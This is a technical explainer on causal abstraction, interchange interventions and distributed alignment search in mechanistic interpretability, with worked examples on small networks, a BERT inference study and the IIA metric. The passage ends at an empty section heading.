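# Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search: the methods, the evidence, and why frontier AI labs mostly used simpler patching

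## What do researchers learn by copying activations from one run of a network into another?

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a complicated system, such as a neural network, implements a simpler algorithm. In AI, it belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), anyone who has a copy of a network already has every low-level causal fact about it. But nobody can understand why a model gave a particular answer by reading through billions of multiplications. Researchers therefore propose a short algorithm that would produce the same behaviour, then test whether the network works that way. To do this, they copy activations, the numbers a network computes internally, from one run into another and see what happens to the output.

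### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. The numbers that come out of a layer are called activations, and they change with each input while the weights stay the same. A neuron here is one position in the list.

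Large language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one long vector of activations for each token. Each layer adds its results to that vector rather than replacing it, so information accumulates from layer to layer. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, credits the idea in its course notes to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Millière and Buckner (2024) compare the stream to an addressable memory in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*. Attention heads, which move information between token positions, read from some parts of the stream and write to others. The model predicts the next word from the stream at the last token.

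Those "parts" need not be neurons. A network small enough to check by hand shows why. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, take two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and a network whose output is positive only when both are true. With the weights rounded, its two hidden neurons compute

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

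and the output is $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$. Neither neuron holds the first input, since each mixes in some of the second. But $0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2$ gives back $x_1$, up to rounding. The first input lies along a direction in the space of activations, at an angle of 20 degrees to the axis of the first neuron. A set of such directions is a subspace.

Large networks also spread concepts over many neurons because they have more concepts than neurons. Millière and Buckner describe work on "superposition", in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between them. A single neuron then takes part in several unrelated concepts. In real language models, *Talking Heads* (2024) traces features that earlier layers write into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read.

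The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a popular tool for finding such directions, is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers work out what each feature means afterwards, typically by looking at the inputs that activate it. In causal abstraction, they instead start with a stated concept and look for its place in the network, which is why *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies the method as "what-then-where".

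### Finding information and finding its use

Probing is the older way to look for a concept in a network. A researcher collects activations and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from them, such as whether a word is a verb. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry that information.

A probe can show that information is present in a network's activations, but the network may compute that information and never use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. A probe may also pick up a spurious correlation, which Leask and Al Moubayed warn can happen even with simple linear probes, or it may learn the task by itself with little help from the representation. Teaching material from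 Stanford describes a check for the second problem, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on a control task that it can solve only by ignoring the linguistic properties at issue, and distrust a probe that does well on both tasks. This is a sensible precaution, but it only strengthens the evidence that the information is present.

To show that a network uses the information in an activation, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the network's behaviour changes. The crudest way is to switch off a neuron or a group of neurons and measure the effect, which is called ablation. The effect is hard to interpret when representations are distributed, because ablation disrupts every concept that shares those neurons. Ablation also shows at best that something in those neurons mattered, not what it was. Swapping in an activation from a run on a different input is more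 precise, because the network keeps working but with altered information.

### One patch, step by step

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as Millière and Buckner's prompts about the capitals of France and Germany. The source is the prompt that supplies the activation, and the base is the prompt whose run the researcher alters.

1. Run the network on the source, "The capital of France is". It outputs "Paris". Save all the activations.
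2. Run it on the base, "The capital of Germany is". It outputs "Berlin". Note how much probability it gives to "Berlin" and to "Paris".
3. Run it on the base again, but at one chosen place (one layer, at one token) overwrite the activation with the one saved from the source. Let the later layers compute as usual from there.
4. Compare the output with that of the unaltered base run. The usual measures are the probability of "Paris" and the difference between the scores that the network gives to "Paris" and "Berlin".

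If "Paris" becomes more likely, the copied activation carried something that distinguishes the two prompts and that later layers use. If nothing changes, that activation alone was not enough to change the answer. Researchers learn little from a single patch, so they repeat the procedure over many layers, positions and prompt pairs. *PatchLens* (2026) adapts the technique for non-experts and presents the results as a line plot of the output against the patched layer.

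The two ends of such a sweep are uninformative. Overwriting the vector for "Germany" with the vector for "France" before the first layer just changes the prompt, and overwriting the last token's vector after the last layer replaces the answer for any pair of prompts. Patching the layers in between shows where the difference between the two prompts travels. Researchers learn at which layer the country stops mattering at its own token, and at which layer something that depends on it has reached the last token.

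The map doesn't show what information the activation carries. Suppose a patch halfway up the network turns "Berlin" into "Paris". The activation might have carried the country, France, from which later layers looked up the capital. Or the lookup might already have happened, and the activation carried "Paris". Both explanations predict the same result, but a researcher can test them with a different base, such as "The official language of Germany is". The patched run should give "French" if the activation carries the country, but there is no reason to expect that if it carries the capital. To choose this base, though, the researcher must already have both explanations in mind.

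### What a stated algorithm adds

An interchange intervention makes that step explicit. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. Geiger's lecture slides, *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the addition of two two-digit numbers as an example. The inputs are the four digits. One intermediate variable, the carry, is 1 if the ones digits add to ten or more and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer comes from the ones digits, and the rest of the answer is the sum of the tens digits and the carry.

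To intervene on such a model, researchers replace one of its rules with a fixed value and let the others run as before. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes this as severing the variable from whatever normally determines it. In 17 + 25, for example, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. If researchers fix the carry at 0, the model gives 32, which is the wrong sum but is the result the algorithm implies if the carry is lost.

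A neural network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables and weights as its rules. Researchers can intervene on it with complete precision, and Geiger and colleagues observe in *Causal Abstraction* that nobody can do this with weather, brains or economies. Researchers can therefore run the same experiment on the algorithm and the network. For example, the base input could be 17 + 25, which has a carry, and the source input 30 + 47, which does not. Replacing the base's carry with the source's in the algorithm gives 32, which is the prediction for the network. To test it, researchers run the network on the base input, overwrite the activation that supposedly holds the carry with its value from the source run, and read the answer.

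If the network outputs 32, the hypothesis has passed one test. If it still outputs 42, the activation either does not hold the carry or is not the only thing that does. If it outputs 77, the answer to the source prompt, the copied activation held far more than a carry, perhaps the whole sum. A patching experiment that scores only movement from the base's answer towards the source's would give 77 the highest score. Under the hypothesis, 77 is a failure, because the algorithm predicts 32, a number that neither unaltered run produces.

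The small true-and-true network is another example. The algorithm copies each input into its own variable and then tests whether both are true. If the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true), swapping the variable for the first input should change the output to "true". Suppose that variable is aligned with the network's first neuron. In the corresponding swap, the first neuron takes its source value, 0.60, and the second keeps its base value, 0.94. The output is $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, which means "false", so the network fails this test even though it gets every ordinary input right. Swapping only the part of the activations along the slanted direction that encodes $x_1$ gives 0.08, which means "true", as predicted. The algorithm therefore describes the network well, but its first variable is encoded along that direction rather than in the first neuron alone. Distributed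 alignment search (DAS) learns such directions from data. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis.

One success may be luck, so researchers run many base and source pairs and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction* that IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy if the base and source are always the same input. Badly chosen pairs cause a similar but less visible problem. For example, the carry is 1 in both 17 + 25 and 38 + 46, so swapping it should change nothing, and an activation unrelated to carrying passes the test as well as the right one would. An IIA figure therefore depends on how many of the pairs could have exposed a wrong hypothesis.

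An interchange intervention is the same operation as an activation patch. The DAS paper by Geiger and colleagues introduces it as "also known as activation patching", and *Causal Abstraction* proposes to treat the two terms as synonyms. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list "interchange intervention" among the technique's other names. In plain patching, a researcher may begin with only a behaviour and a pair of prompts, and the score measures how far the output moved. A researcher using an interchange intervention also needs an algorithm, a guess at where the network represents each of its variables, and a score for whether the algorithm correctly predicts the output. This takes more work before the first experiment, but it produces a claim that experiments can disprove in more ways.

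### The researchers behind the programme

Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and Noah Goodman, who wrote the DAS paper, all worked at Stanford. Geiger's *Research Highlights* lists a series of papers by members of this circle, beginning in 2019. In October 2023, shortly before he finished his doctorate in linguistics, Geiger started the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group (Pr(Ai)²R), a remote non-profit. The funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $737,000 over two years for it. By spring 2026 Geiger worked at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and was teaching a course on the subject at Stanford with Icard and others. Neel Nanda and Jack Lindsey were among the guest lecturers. Both had also co-written *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai, Batson and colleagues, 2025) with Geiger, Nanda for Google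 DeepMind and Lindsey for Anthropic. The two sides share an operation and know each other's work, so it is puzzling that the frontier labs seem to have taken up plain patching much more readily than the theory built around it.

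## When does a neural network count as implementing an algorithm?

Causality researchers outside AI developed the theory behind interchange interventions. They wanted to know when a detailed model and a coarse model of the same system agree about cause and effect. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, traces the theory to Rubenstein and colleagues' *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), which took its motivating example from medicine. Some experiments had suggested that higher total cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease, and others that it lowers it. Total cholesterol includes LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently. "Raise total cholesterol by 20 points" therefore doesn't specify a single intervention. The effect depends on which kind goes up, so a model that includes only the total can't predict it.

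Rubenstein and colleagues defined an "exact transformation", a relation between two models that rules out this kind of inconsistency. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern proposed a series of stricter definitions. One of them, constructive abstraction, requires each variable of the coarse model to stand for its own separate group of variables in the detailed model. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied this definition to neural networks, with the network as the detailed model and the algorithm as the coarse one. The definition suits neural networks because a group of neurons can stand for one concept, and because the algorithm may have far fewer connections than the network.

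### The definition

To compare a network $\mathcal{L}$ with an algorithm $\mathcal{H}$, a researcher first has to supply an alignment. This assigns each variable $X$ of the algorithm its own group of neurons, and puts neurons that correspond to nothing in the algorithm into a leftover group. It also gives each variable a translation $\pi_X$ from the activations of its group to a value of $X$, for example from 0.9 to "the carry is 1". In *Causal Abstraction*, whose journal version appeared in 2025, Geiger and colleagues then state the condition as

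$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_{i})\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

- $i$ is an intervention on the network, which fixes certain groups of neurons, including the input, at chosen values.
- $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network under that intervention, and $\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i)$ is the list of values that all its neurons then take.
- $\tau$ translates this list into values for the algorithm's variables by applying each $\pi_X$ to its group.
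- $\omega$ translates the intervention itself, from "fix these neurons at these activations" to "fix this variable at this value".
- $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm under the translated intervention.

A researcher can intervene on the network, run it and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm with it. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if both routes give the same result for every intervention that $\omega$ can translate. The definition doesn't cover interventions on only part of a group, because $\omega$ can't translate them.

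Researchers don't know the translation for a hidden layer in advance, so they derive it by running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs. If the carry is 1 for some input, the activations of the network's carry group on that input count as "1". Activations that no input produces have no translation, which is why the tests use activations copied from real runs. If two inputs produce identical activations in a group but different values of the algorithm's variable, no consistent translation exists and the alignment fails. The definition doesn't limit how complicated a translation may be, so it can be criticized as trivial.

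### Adding three numbers

Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that receives three digits and outputs their sum. They hypothesize that it computes $(x+y)+z$, with the intermediate sum $x+y$ at one location and $z$ at another. The base input (1, 2, 3) has an intermediate sum of 3 and an answer of 6, while the source input (4, 5, 6) has an intermediate sum of 9. Replacing the base run's intermediate sum with the source's makes the algorithm output 9 + 3 = 12.

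The researcher then makes the same swap in the network, at the location that supposedly holds $x+y$. An output of 12 matches the prediction. An output of 6 (the unchanged answer) or 15 (the source's answer) counts against the hypothesis, as in the carry example.

Even an output of 12 is weak evidence with these numbers. Each source digit is 3 more than the corresponding base digit, so a location that held $y+z$ would also give 12, as 1 + (5 + 6), and so would one that held $x+z$. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, a location that held $x+y$ would still give 12, but the other two would give 15. The exact definition requires the network to match the algorithm on every ordered pair of base and source, which is a million pairs because there are 1,000 possible inputs. It also requires a matching result for the location of $z$.

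These swaps are necessary because a network can add correctly without following the algorithm's steps. An appendix to the 2021 paper describes a network with three hidden units that compute $x+y$, $x+y+z$ and $z$, and an output that copies the second unit. This network gets every sum right, and a probe would recover $x+y$ perfectly from the first unit. But replacing the first unit's value has no effect, because the output doesn't depend on it. The network outputs 6 where the algorithm gives 12. Across all million pairs, the swap gives the algorithm's answer only for the 6.7% in which base and source have the same $x+y$. The network instead implements the algorithm that adds all three numbers in a single step.

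### Measuring partial success

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap, so researchers need a graded measure. Geiger and colleagues credit IIA to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) and define it as

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i\sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{out}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_i))\big) = \mathrm{out}\big(\mathrm{Solve}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})\big)\big]\Big].$$

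Here $P$ is a probability distribution over interventions, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over interventions drawn from $P$, "out" denotes the output variable, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The network with the unused unit has an ordinary accuracy of 100%, but its IIA for the variable $x+y$ is 6.7% if $P$ gives all pairs equal probability.

IIA is one version of approximate abstraction, which Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern introduced in 2019. *Causal Abstraction* gives a general form in which the researcher chooses a distribution over interventions, a way to compare the network's translated state with the algorithm's state, and a statistic to summarize the comparisons. IIA compares only the outputs and takes the mean. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern instead took the largest distance, the worst case.

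These choices can change whether a model counts as implementing an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues consider a model that adds only multiples of ten as an approximation of ordinary addition. Suppose it rounds both numbers down to a multiple of ten and adds them, and we compare the result with the true sum rounded down the same way. If all last digits are equally likely, the result is exactly right 55% of the time and 10 too low whenever the ones digits carry. The average error is 4.5, as they calculate, and the worst error is 10. If $P$ includes only numbers that end in 0 to 4, the result is always right. An IIA of 95% is similarly ambiguous, because the failures could be scattered at random or all fall on the inputs that matter most.

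### The 2021 experiment

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their dataset, MQNLI, contains sentences such as "every baker eats no bread", built from a template with fixed slots for elements such as quantifiers, negation and adjectives. An algorithm generates the correct labels by comparing the two sentences word by word and then phrase by phrase, computing at each step how the expressions relate ("stale bread" entails "bread", for example). The researchers could therefore test whether a trained network goes through the same intermediate steps.

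They compared BERT, a transformer already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, with a BiLSTM, an older type of network, trained from scratch. Both trained on 500,000 examples and labelled over 99% of them correctly. On the 10,000 test examples, which require generalizing to new combinations, BERT got 88.50% right and the BiLSTM 46.32%. The best earlier model, whose architecture copied the structure of the labelling algorithm, had reached 80.21%.

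For each of 14 intermediate steps, the researchers wrote a reduced algorithm that computes that step and then goes straight to the answer. Suppose the base is the entailment "some baker eats some stale bread" followed by "some baker eats some bread". The source can be any example whose second object is narrower than its first, such as "book" followed by "old book". Swapping in the source's relation between the objects changes the algorithm's answer from entailment to neutral, since eating some bread doesn't imply eating some stale bread. The network's answer should also change to neutral when the researchers swap the activation that encodes this relation.

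The researchers sampled 1,000 examples and ran the swap on every ordered pair in which the network had labelled both examples correctly, at a range of token positions in 11 of BERT's layers. They then looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the algorithm's answer. Within such a set, the reduced algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. For almost all of the algorithm's steps, they found sets of significant size in BERT and much smaller ones in the BiLSTM. The best location for the relation between the objects was the fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence. The researchers could detect this relation with probes at nearly every location they tried, but swaps worked at only a few.

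This is good evidence that BERT had some of the algorithm's intermediate steps, but weaker evidence that it ran the whole algorithm. The researchers tested each step separately, never the full tree at once. They also picked the sets after seeing the results, and a set needed only one pair in which the swap should have changed the answer. But the BiLSTM's sets were small, which suggests that this lenient rule doesn't fully explain BERT's results.

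Besides whole sentences, both networks had trained on pairs of phrases labelled with the relations that the algorithm computes as intermediate steps. Without those extra examples, BERT's test accuracy fell from 88.50% to 54.51%. The experiment therefore shows that interchange interventions can detect structure that training encouraged, but it provides less evidence about whether networks develop such structure without that encouragement. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* describes BERT's representation of these relations as partial, and proposes training the network until that representation is complete.

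### Changing part of a value

The 2021 definitions work with whole neurons, which is a problem if a concept lies along a direction shared by many neurons, as in the small true-and-true network. In the 2025 version of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues solve this with a more general kind of intervention called an "interventional," which modifies a variable's existing rule. An ordinary ("hard") intervention replaces the rule with a constant, and a "soft" one replaces it with a different rule.

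For example, suppose a variable holds 273 and a researcher sets its tens digit to 4. The new value is 273 − 70 + 40 = 243. This value depends on the original one, so the intervention can't be described as setting the variable to a constant. The same is true of changing an activation along one direction while leaving its other components alone.

Geiger and colleagues count a modification as setting a variable only if it meets two requirements. Interventions on different parts must give the same result in any order, and when two interventions target the same part, the later one must override the earlier one. Setting digits meets both requirements. Flipping a bit fails the second, because flipping it twice restores the original value, whereas the second flip alone would change it. They call parts of a network "modular features" if interventions on them obey these rules and a reversible translation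 of the activations gives access to them. DAS looks for rotations, which are one kind of reversible translation. The theory also allows non-linear translations, because the researchers did not want to assume that networks always store concepts along straight directions.

### Three ways to simplify a network

The 2025 paper also proves that any alignment consists of three operations. Marginalization drops variables, variable merge combines several variables into one, and value merge treats several values of a variable as the same.

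The example is a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. Its three hidden units compute $x_1-x_2$, $x_2-x_1$ and $x_1+x_2$, with negative results set to zero, and the output is half their sum. For 5 and 3, the units hold 2, 0 and 8, so the output is 5. Marginalization removes the third unit, and the output step computes $x_1+x_2$ directly from the inputs instead. Variable merge combines the first two units into one variable, whose value here is the pair (2, 0). Value merge then reduces that pair to whether the first number is larger. The resulting algorithm checks which number is larger and outputs it.

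Geiger and colleagues present this algorithm as a constructive abstraction of the network, but the last step fails their own definition. With (10, 3) as the base and (5, 3) as the source, the first number is larger in both, so swapping the merged variable should leave the answer at 10. In the network, however, the swap replaces (7, 0) with (2, 0), and the output becomes half of 2 + 0 + 13, which is 7.5. The network and the algorithm agree on every ordinary input, but they give different answers under this intervention because the network uses how much larger the first number is, while the algorithm only keeps track of which one is larger.

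The cholesterol model has the same flaw, since it gives one value to states with different effects. Merging values is safe only when nothing downstream depends on the difference. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with an example from philosophy. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, it's misleading to say that crimson made it peck, because scarlet would have done so too. Another of their examples, a hand-built network that compares two pairs of shapes, does pass all its interchange interventions, according to code they published with the paper.

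### What the common language is worth

The most ambitious claim in the 2025 paper is that causal abstraction covers most of mechanistic interpretability. Geiger and colleagues restate activation patching, ablation, circuit analysis, causal scrubbing, SAEs, steering and several other methods in terms of causal abstraction. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations.

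The restatements are useful mainly because they show how little researchers claim when they use some of these methods. A patching study that tests whether a hidden vector carries the effect of the input on the output corresponds to a chain of three variables: input, vector and output. An ablation study corresponds to a model with an input, an output and a switch for whether the researcher removed something. Neither model has a variable for what the activations represent. Even LIME, which explains a prediction by imitating the network's outputs on similar inputs, fits the framework as a model in which the input leads directly to the output. Being a special case of causal abstraction therefore doesn't show that a method is good, and practitioners still need to know which algorithm it tests.

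Some methods fit the causal abstraction framework less neatly. Causal scrubbing uses its stated algorithm only to choose which activations to swap, and never intervenes on the algorithm itself. An SAE qualifies as a reversible translation only if it reconstructs activations perfectly, and Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that none does in practice. Steering can push activations to values that no input would produce. The framework can describe such interventions, but Geiger and colleagues write that an analysis built on them alone may show how to control a network's reasoning without explaining that reasoning.

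The common language also makes results easier to compare, because it treats measures of fit such as IIA and the change in a model's output scores as versions of approximate abstraction. Two research groups can then see whether they chose the same interventions and the same statistic. But the theory doesn't determine which choice is right for a given purpose, or how high a score must be to justify trusting an explanation. Zhang calls the theory incomplete and says that it mainly formalizes existing methods. That seems fair for the unification, since a researcher who only wants to know which layer matters can run the same patches without the theory and get the same numbers.

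Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, write that causal abstraction still has no unified formalism and that there is no consensus on which of several related definitions fits which situation. They propose a unified formalism based on category theory, along with a stricter definition under which each rule of the algorithm must correspond to its own arrangement of parts in the network. Constructive abstraction requires only that the algorithm and the network respond alike to interventions. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical examples would meet the stricter standard.

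A practitioner with a good hypothesis still has to find where the network represents each variable, because the definitions only describe how to check a guess. In the 2021 experiment, Geiger and colleagues judged it intractable to test every possible location, so they tried a limited set of token positions. They swapped the whole activation vector at each position, so they could not have isolated a variable that shares its vector with others.

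## How does distributed alignment search find where a variable is stored?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) removes two limits of the earlier work. The first was that researchers had to find where a network holds a variable by guessing a group of neurons, running the swaps and moving on to the next guess. Even a layer of 32 neurons contains 601 million different groups of 16, and Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing them all would take about 600 million seconds, or 19 years. For groups of 32 among the 768 activations in a single BERT vector, they estimate 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds. In practice researchers tried a few plausible groups, so a low score could mean that the algorithm was wrong or that they had looked in the wrong place.

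The other limit was the assumption that each variable has its own neurons. Even a complete search would fail where variables share neurons. DAS looks for directions instead of individual neurons, using gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the networks.

### The true-and-true network in full

Geiger and colleagues built the small true-and-true network by rotating its two inputs 20 degrees, so its weights of 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of that angle. In the test described earlier, the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and the algorithm's output after swapping the first input is "true". The table compares the two ways of making that swap in the network, where the output is $y = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$.

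| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base with the source's first neuron | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base after rotating, swapping and rotating back | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

For the last row, we rotate both pairs of activations back by 20 degrees. The base's activations become (0, 1) and the source's become (1, 1), so each coordinate holds one input. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's changes (0, 1) into (1, 1). Rotating forward by 20 degrees gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network finishes its computation from there.

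Copying the source's entire activation vector would also give 0.08, so this pair is not evidence that the swap moved only the first input. If the source is (1, 0) instead, copying the entire vector gives "false", while the rotated swap still gives "true", as the algorithm predicts.

Four possible inputs make sixteen ordered pairs of base and source. Swapping the first neuron gives the algorithm's answer on fifteen of them, so its IIA is 94%, even though the first neuron isn't where the network stores the first input. Twelve of the sixteen swaps shouldn't change the algorithm's answer, and the neuron swap gets all of these right, along with three of the four that should change it. The rotated swap gets all sixteen right.

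Geiger and colleagues knew which angle to rotate by because they had chosen the weights. The hidden layer also has no nonlinear function, so rotating the activations back undoes the first step of the computation. Nobody knows the correct rotation for a trained network in advance, and there are far more ways to rotate a vector of 768 numbers than a vector of two.

### The swap in general

Geiger and colleagues call the operation a distributed interchange intervention. If $h_b$ is the base's activation vector and $h_{s_j}$ is the vector from the source for variable $j$, the new vector is

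$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\Big(\mathrm{Proj}_{Y_0}(R\,h_b) + \sum_{j} \mathrm{Proj}_{Y_j}(R\,h_{s_j})\Big).$$

$R$ is an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect vectors but can't stretch them. After the rotation, each variable gets its own set of coordinates $Y_j$, and $Y_0$ contains the remaining coordinates. $\mathrm{Proj}$ keeps one set of coordinates and sets the others to zero. The variables' coordinates therefore come from the sources, the rest come from the base, and $R^{-1}$ converts the result back to the original coordinates that the next layer uses.

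With only one variable, the formula reduces to

$$h^{*} = h_b + U U^{\top}(h_s - h_b),$$

where the columns of $U$ are $k$ directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. In the small network, $U$ is the single direction (0.94, 0.34). The source measures 1 along it and the base measures 0, so the swap adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base's (−0.34, 0.94), which again gives (0.60, 1.28). Later implementations often learn only these $k$ directions rather than the whole matrix, which saves computation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, does so, as does *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026), which searches language models for a subspace that separates metaphorical from literal sentences.

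Requiring the directions to be at right angles limits what the search can find. Laird (2024), in *Distributed Alignment Search*, justifies the requirement by saying that the algorithm's variables are independent. But a network could store two independent variables along directions 60 degrees apart, and then no rotation would give each its own coordinate. The true-and-true network avoids this problem because its designers built it from a rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* relaxes the requirement by learning an invertible linear map that may also stretch the space. Geiger and colleagues mention non-linear maps as another possibility, but these have their own difficulties.

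### Learning the rotation

To run DAS on a trained network, researchers go through six steps.

1. Freeze the network's weights and write down the algorithm. Only the rotation will change.
2. Create training examples. Each has a base, a source for every variable to swap, and a label, which is the algorithm's answer after the swap. If the algorithm has two intermediate variables, some examples swap both, from two different sources, and others swap only one.
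3. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of coordinates $k$ for each variable.
4. Run the frozen network on the base and the sources, make the swap in the rotated coordinates, and let the later layers finish.
5. Compare the network's output with the label, adjust $R$ slightly to reduce the error, and repeat with other examples.
6. Measure IIA on new pairs that played no part in the training.

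The error in the fifth step is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_R\big(y^{*} \mid b, s\big),$$

where $y^{*}$ is the algorithm's answer after the swap and $p_R$ is the probability that the network gives to that answer. The loss is near zero when the network is confident of the predicted answer and grows as its probability falls.

IIA would not work as a training target because it only measures how often the output is right. In the small network, swapping along the first neuron's axis gives −0.26, and swapping along a direction 10 degrees closer to the right one gives −0.06. Both outputs mean "false" when the correct answer is "true", so both count as failures. But the second output is closer to "true" and has a lower loss, and gradient descent can use that difference to improve the direction.

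Like a probe, DAS learns from labelled examples, but each label is the output the network should produce after a swap. A direction that later layers ignore therefore can't improve DAS's score on its own.

### What the researcher still has to choose

Gradient descent finds the rotation, but it doesn't choose the layer, the token position or $k$. Researchers usually still search for the layer and position by brute force, because there are few enough of them to try. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) and *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), two studies of how language models process syntax, both train a separate rotation at every layer and every position in their sentence templates. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tries every second layer and keeps the best one.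 *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a second network to choose the token positions.

Trying many settings and keeping the best one also raises the reported score. Geiger and colleagues train each rotation from three random starting points and report the best result. This is a reasonable way to test whether a good alignment exists, since gradient descent can get stuck on a poor one. But the best score will be inflated unless it is measured again on pairs not used to choose it. *Causal Drawbridges* uses five random starts and, as a control, trains a second rotation on the same sentences with the labels flipped. If the search could fit the flipped labels just as easily, a high score on the original labels would be weak evidence about the network.

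Before the search can begin, DAS needs thousands of pairs of inputs for which the algorithm gives a definite answer after the swap. This is its most demanding requirement, and it means researchers must be able to vary each intermediate variable at will. That is easy for artificial tasks such as addition or comparing shapes, but much harder for a behaviour that nobody can yet describe as an algorithm.

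### Two pairs of objects

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects in two pairs, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. Geiger and colleagues represented the objects as random vectors and trained a small three-layer network on 1.92 million examples. The network got every test example right, including those with objects it had never seen.

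The natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results. Suppose the base is (A, A, B, B) and the source is (C, D, E, E). Replacing the base's left result, "same", with the source's, "different", should change the answer from true to false. The swap should transfer only this result, without any information about C or D themselves.

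Two other algorithms solve the task. One computes only the left result as an intermediate step and does the rest at the end. The other stores the first object and makes every comparison at the end. For each algorithm, the researchers compared DAS with two ways of assigning variables to whole neurons. The brute-force search tries successive windows of neighbouring neurons. The "localist" alignment takes the rotation that DAS learned and replaces each direction with a single neuron that contributes strongly to it.

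| Intermediate variables | DAS | Brute-force search | Localist alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs' results | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left pair's result only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

These are the best IIA values across the settings tested, and guessing would score about 0.50. DAS found the two results almost perfectly, while the neuron-based methods mostly missed them. DAS also failed to find the identity of the first object. That failure matters just as much, because researchers would learn nothing from a method that could confirm any hypothesis.

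The brute-force baseline is weaker than its name suggests because it tested only groups of neighbouring neurons. By the paper's count, a layer of 32 neurons has 32 such groups of 16, out of 601 million possible groups of that size. The localist alignment scored 0.73, so the search had missed a better group. The gap between 0.73 and 1.00 is therefore a fairer measure of what rotation added, although 0.73 may not be the highest score possible with whole neurons.

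The perfect score comes from the network's first layer, which has 16 neurons. Each variable gets eight coordinates, so the two variables fill the whole layer. With two coordinates each in the same layer, IIA is still 0.97, and with one each it is 0.88. The best IIA for the two-result algorithm falls to 0.67 in the second layer and 0.53 in the third. The network has probably begun to combine the two results by then, so neither can be swapped on its own.

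Geiger and colleagues also asked whether the "left pair matches" subspace stored a relation or just the two objects together. They kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one within that subspace to find the identity of the first object. IIA stayed at about 0.50, and they concluded that the network represents an abstract relation. The conclusion is plausible, but the second search adds little evidence to the table above. DAS had already failed to find the first object anywhere in the layer, so it was unlikely to find it in one part of the layer.

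### DAS on a network that has learned nothing

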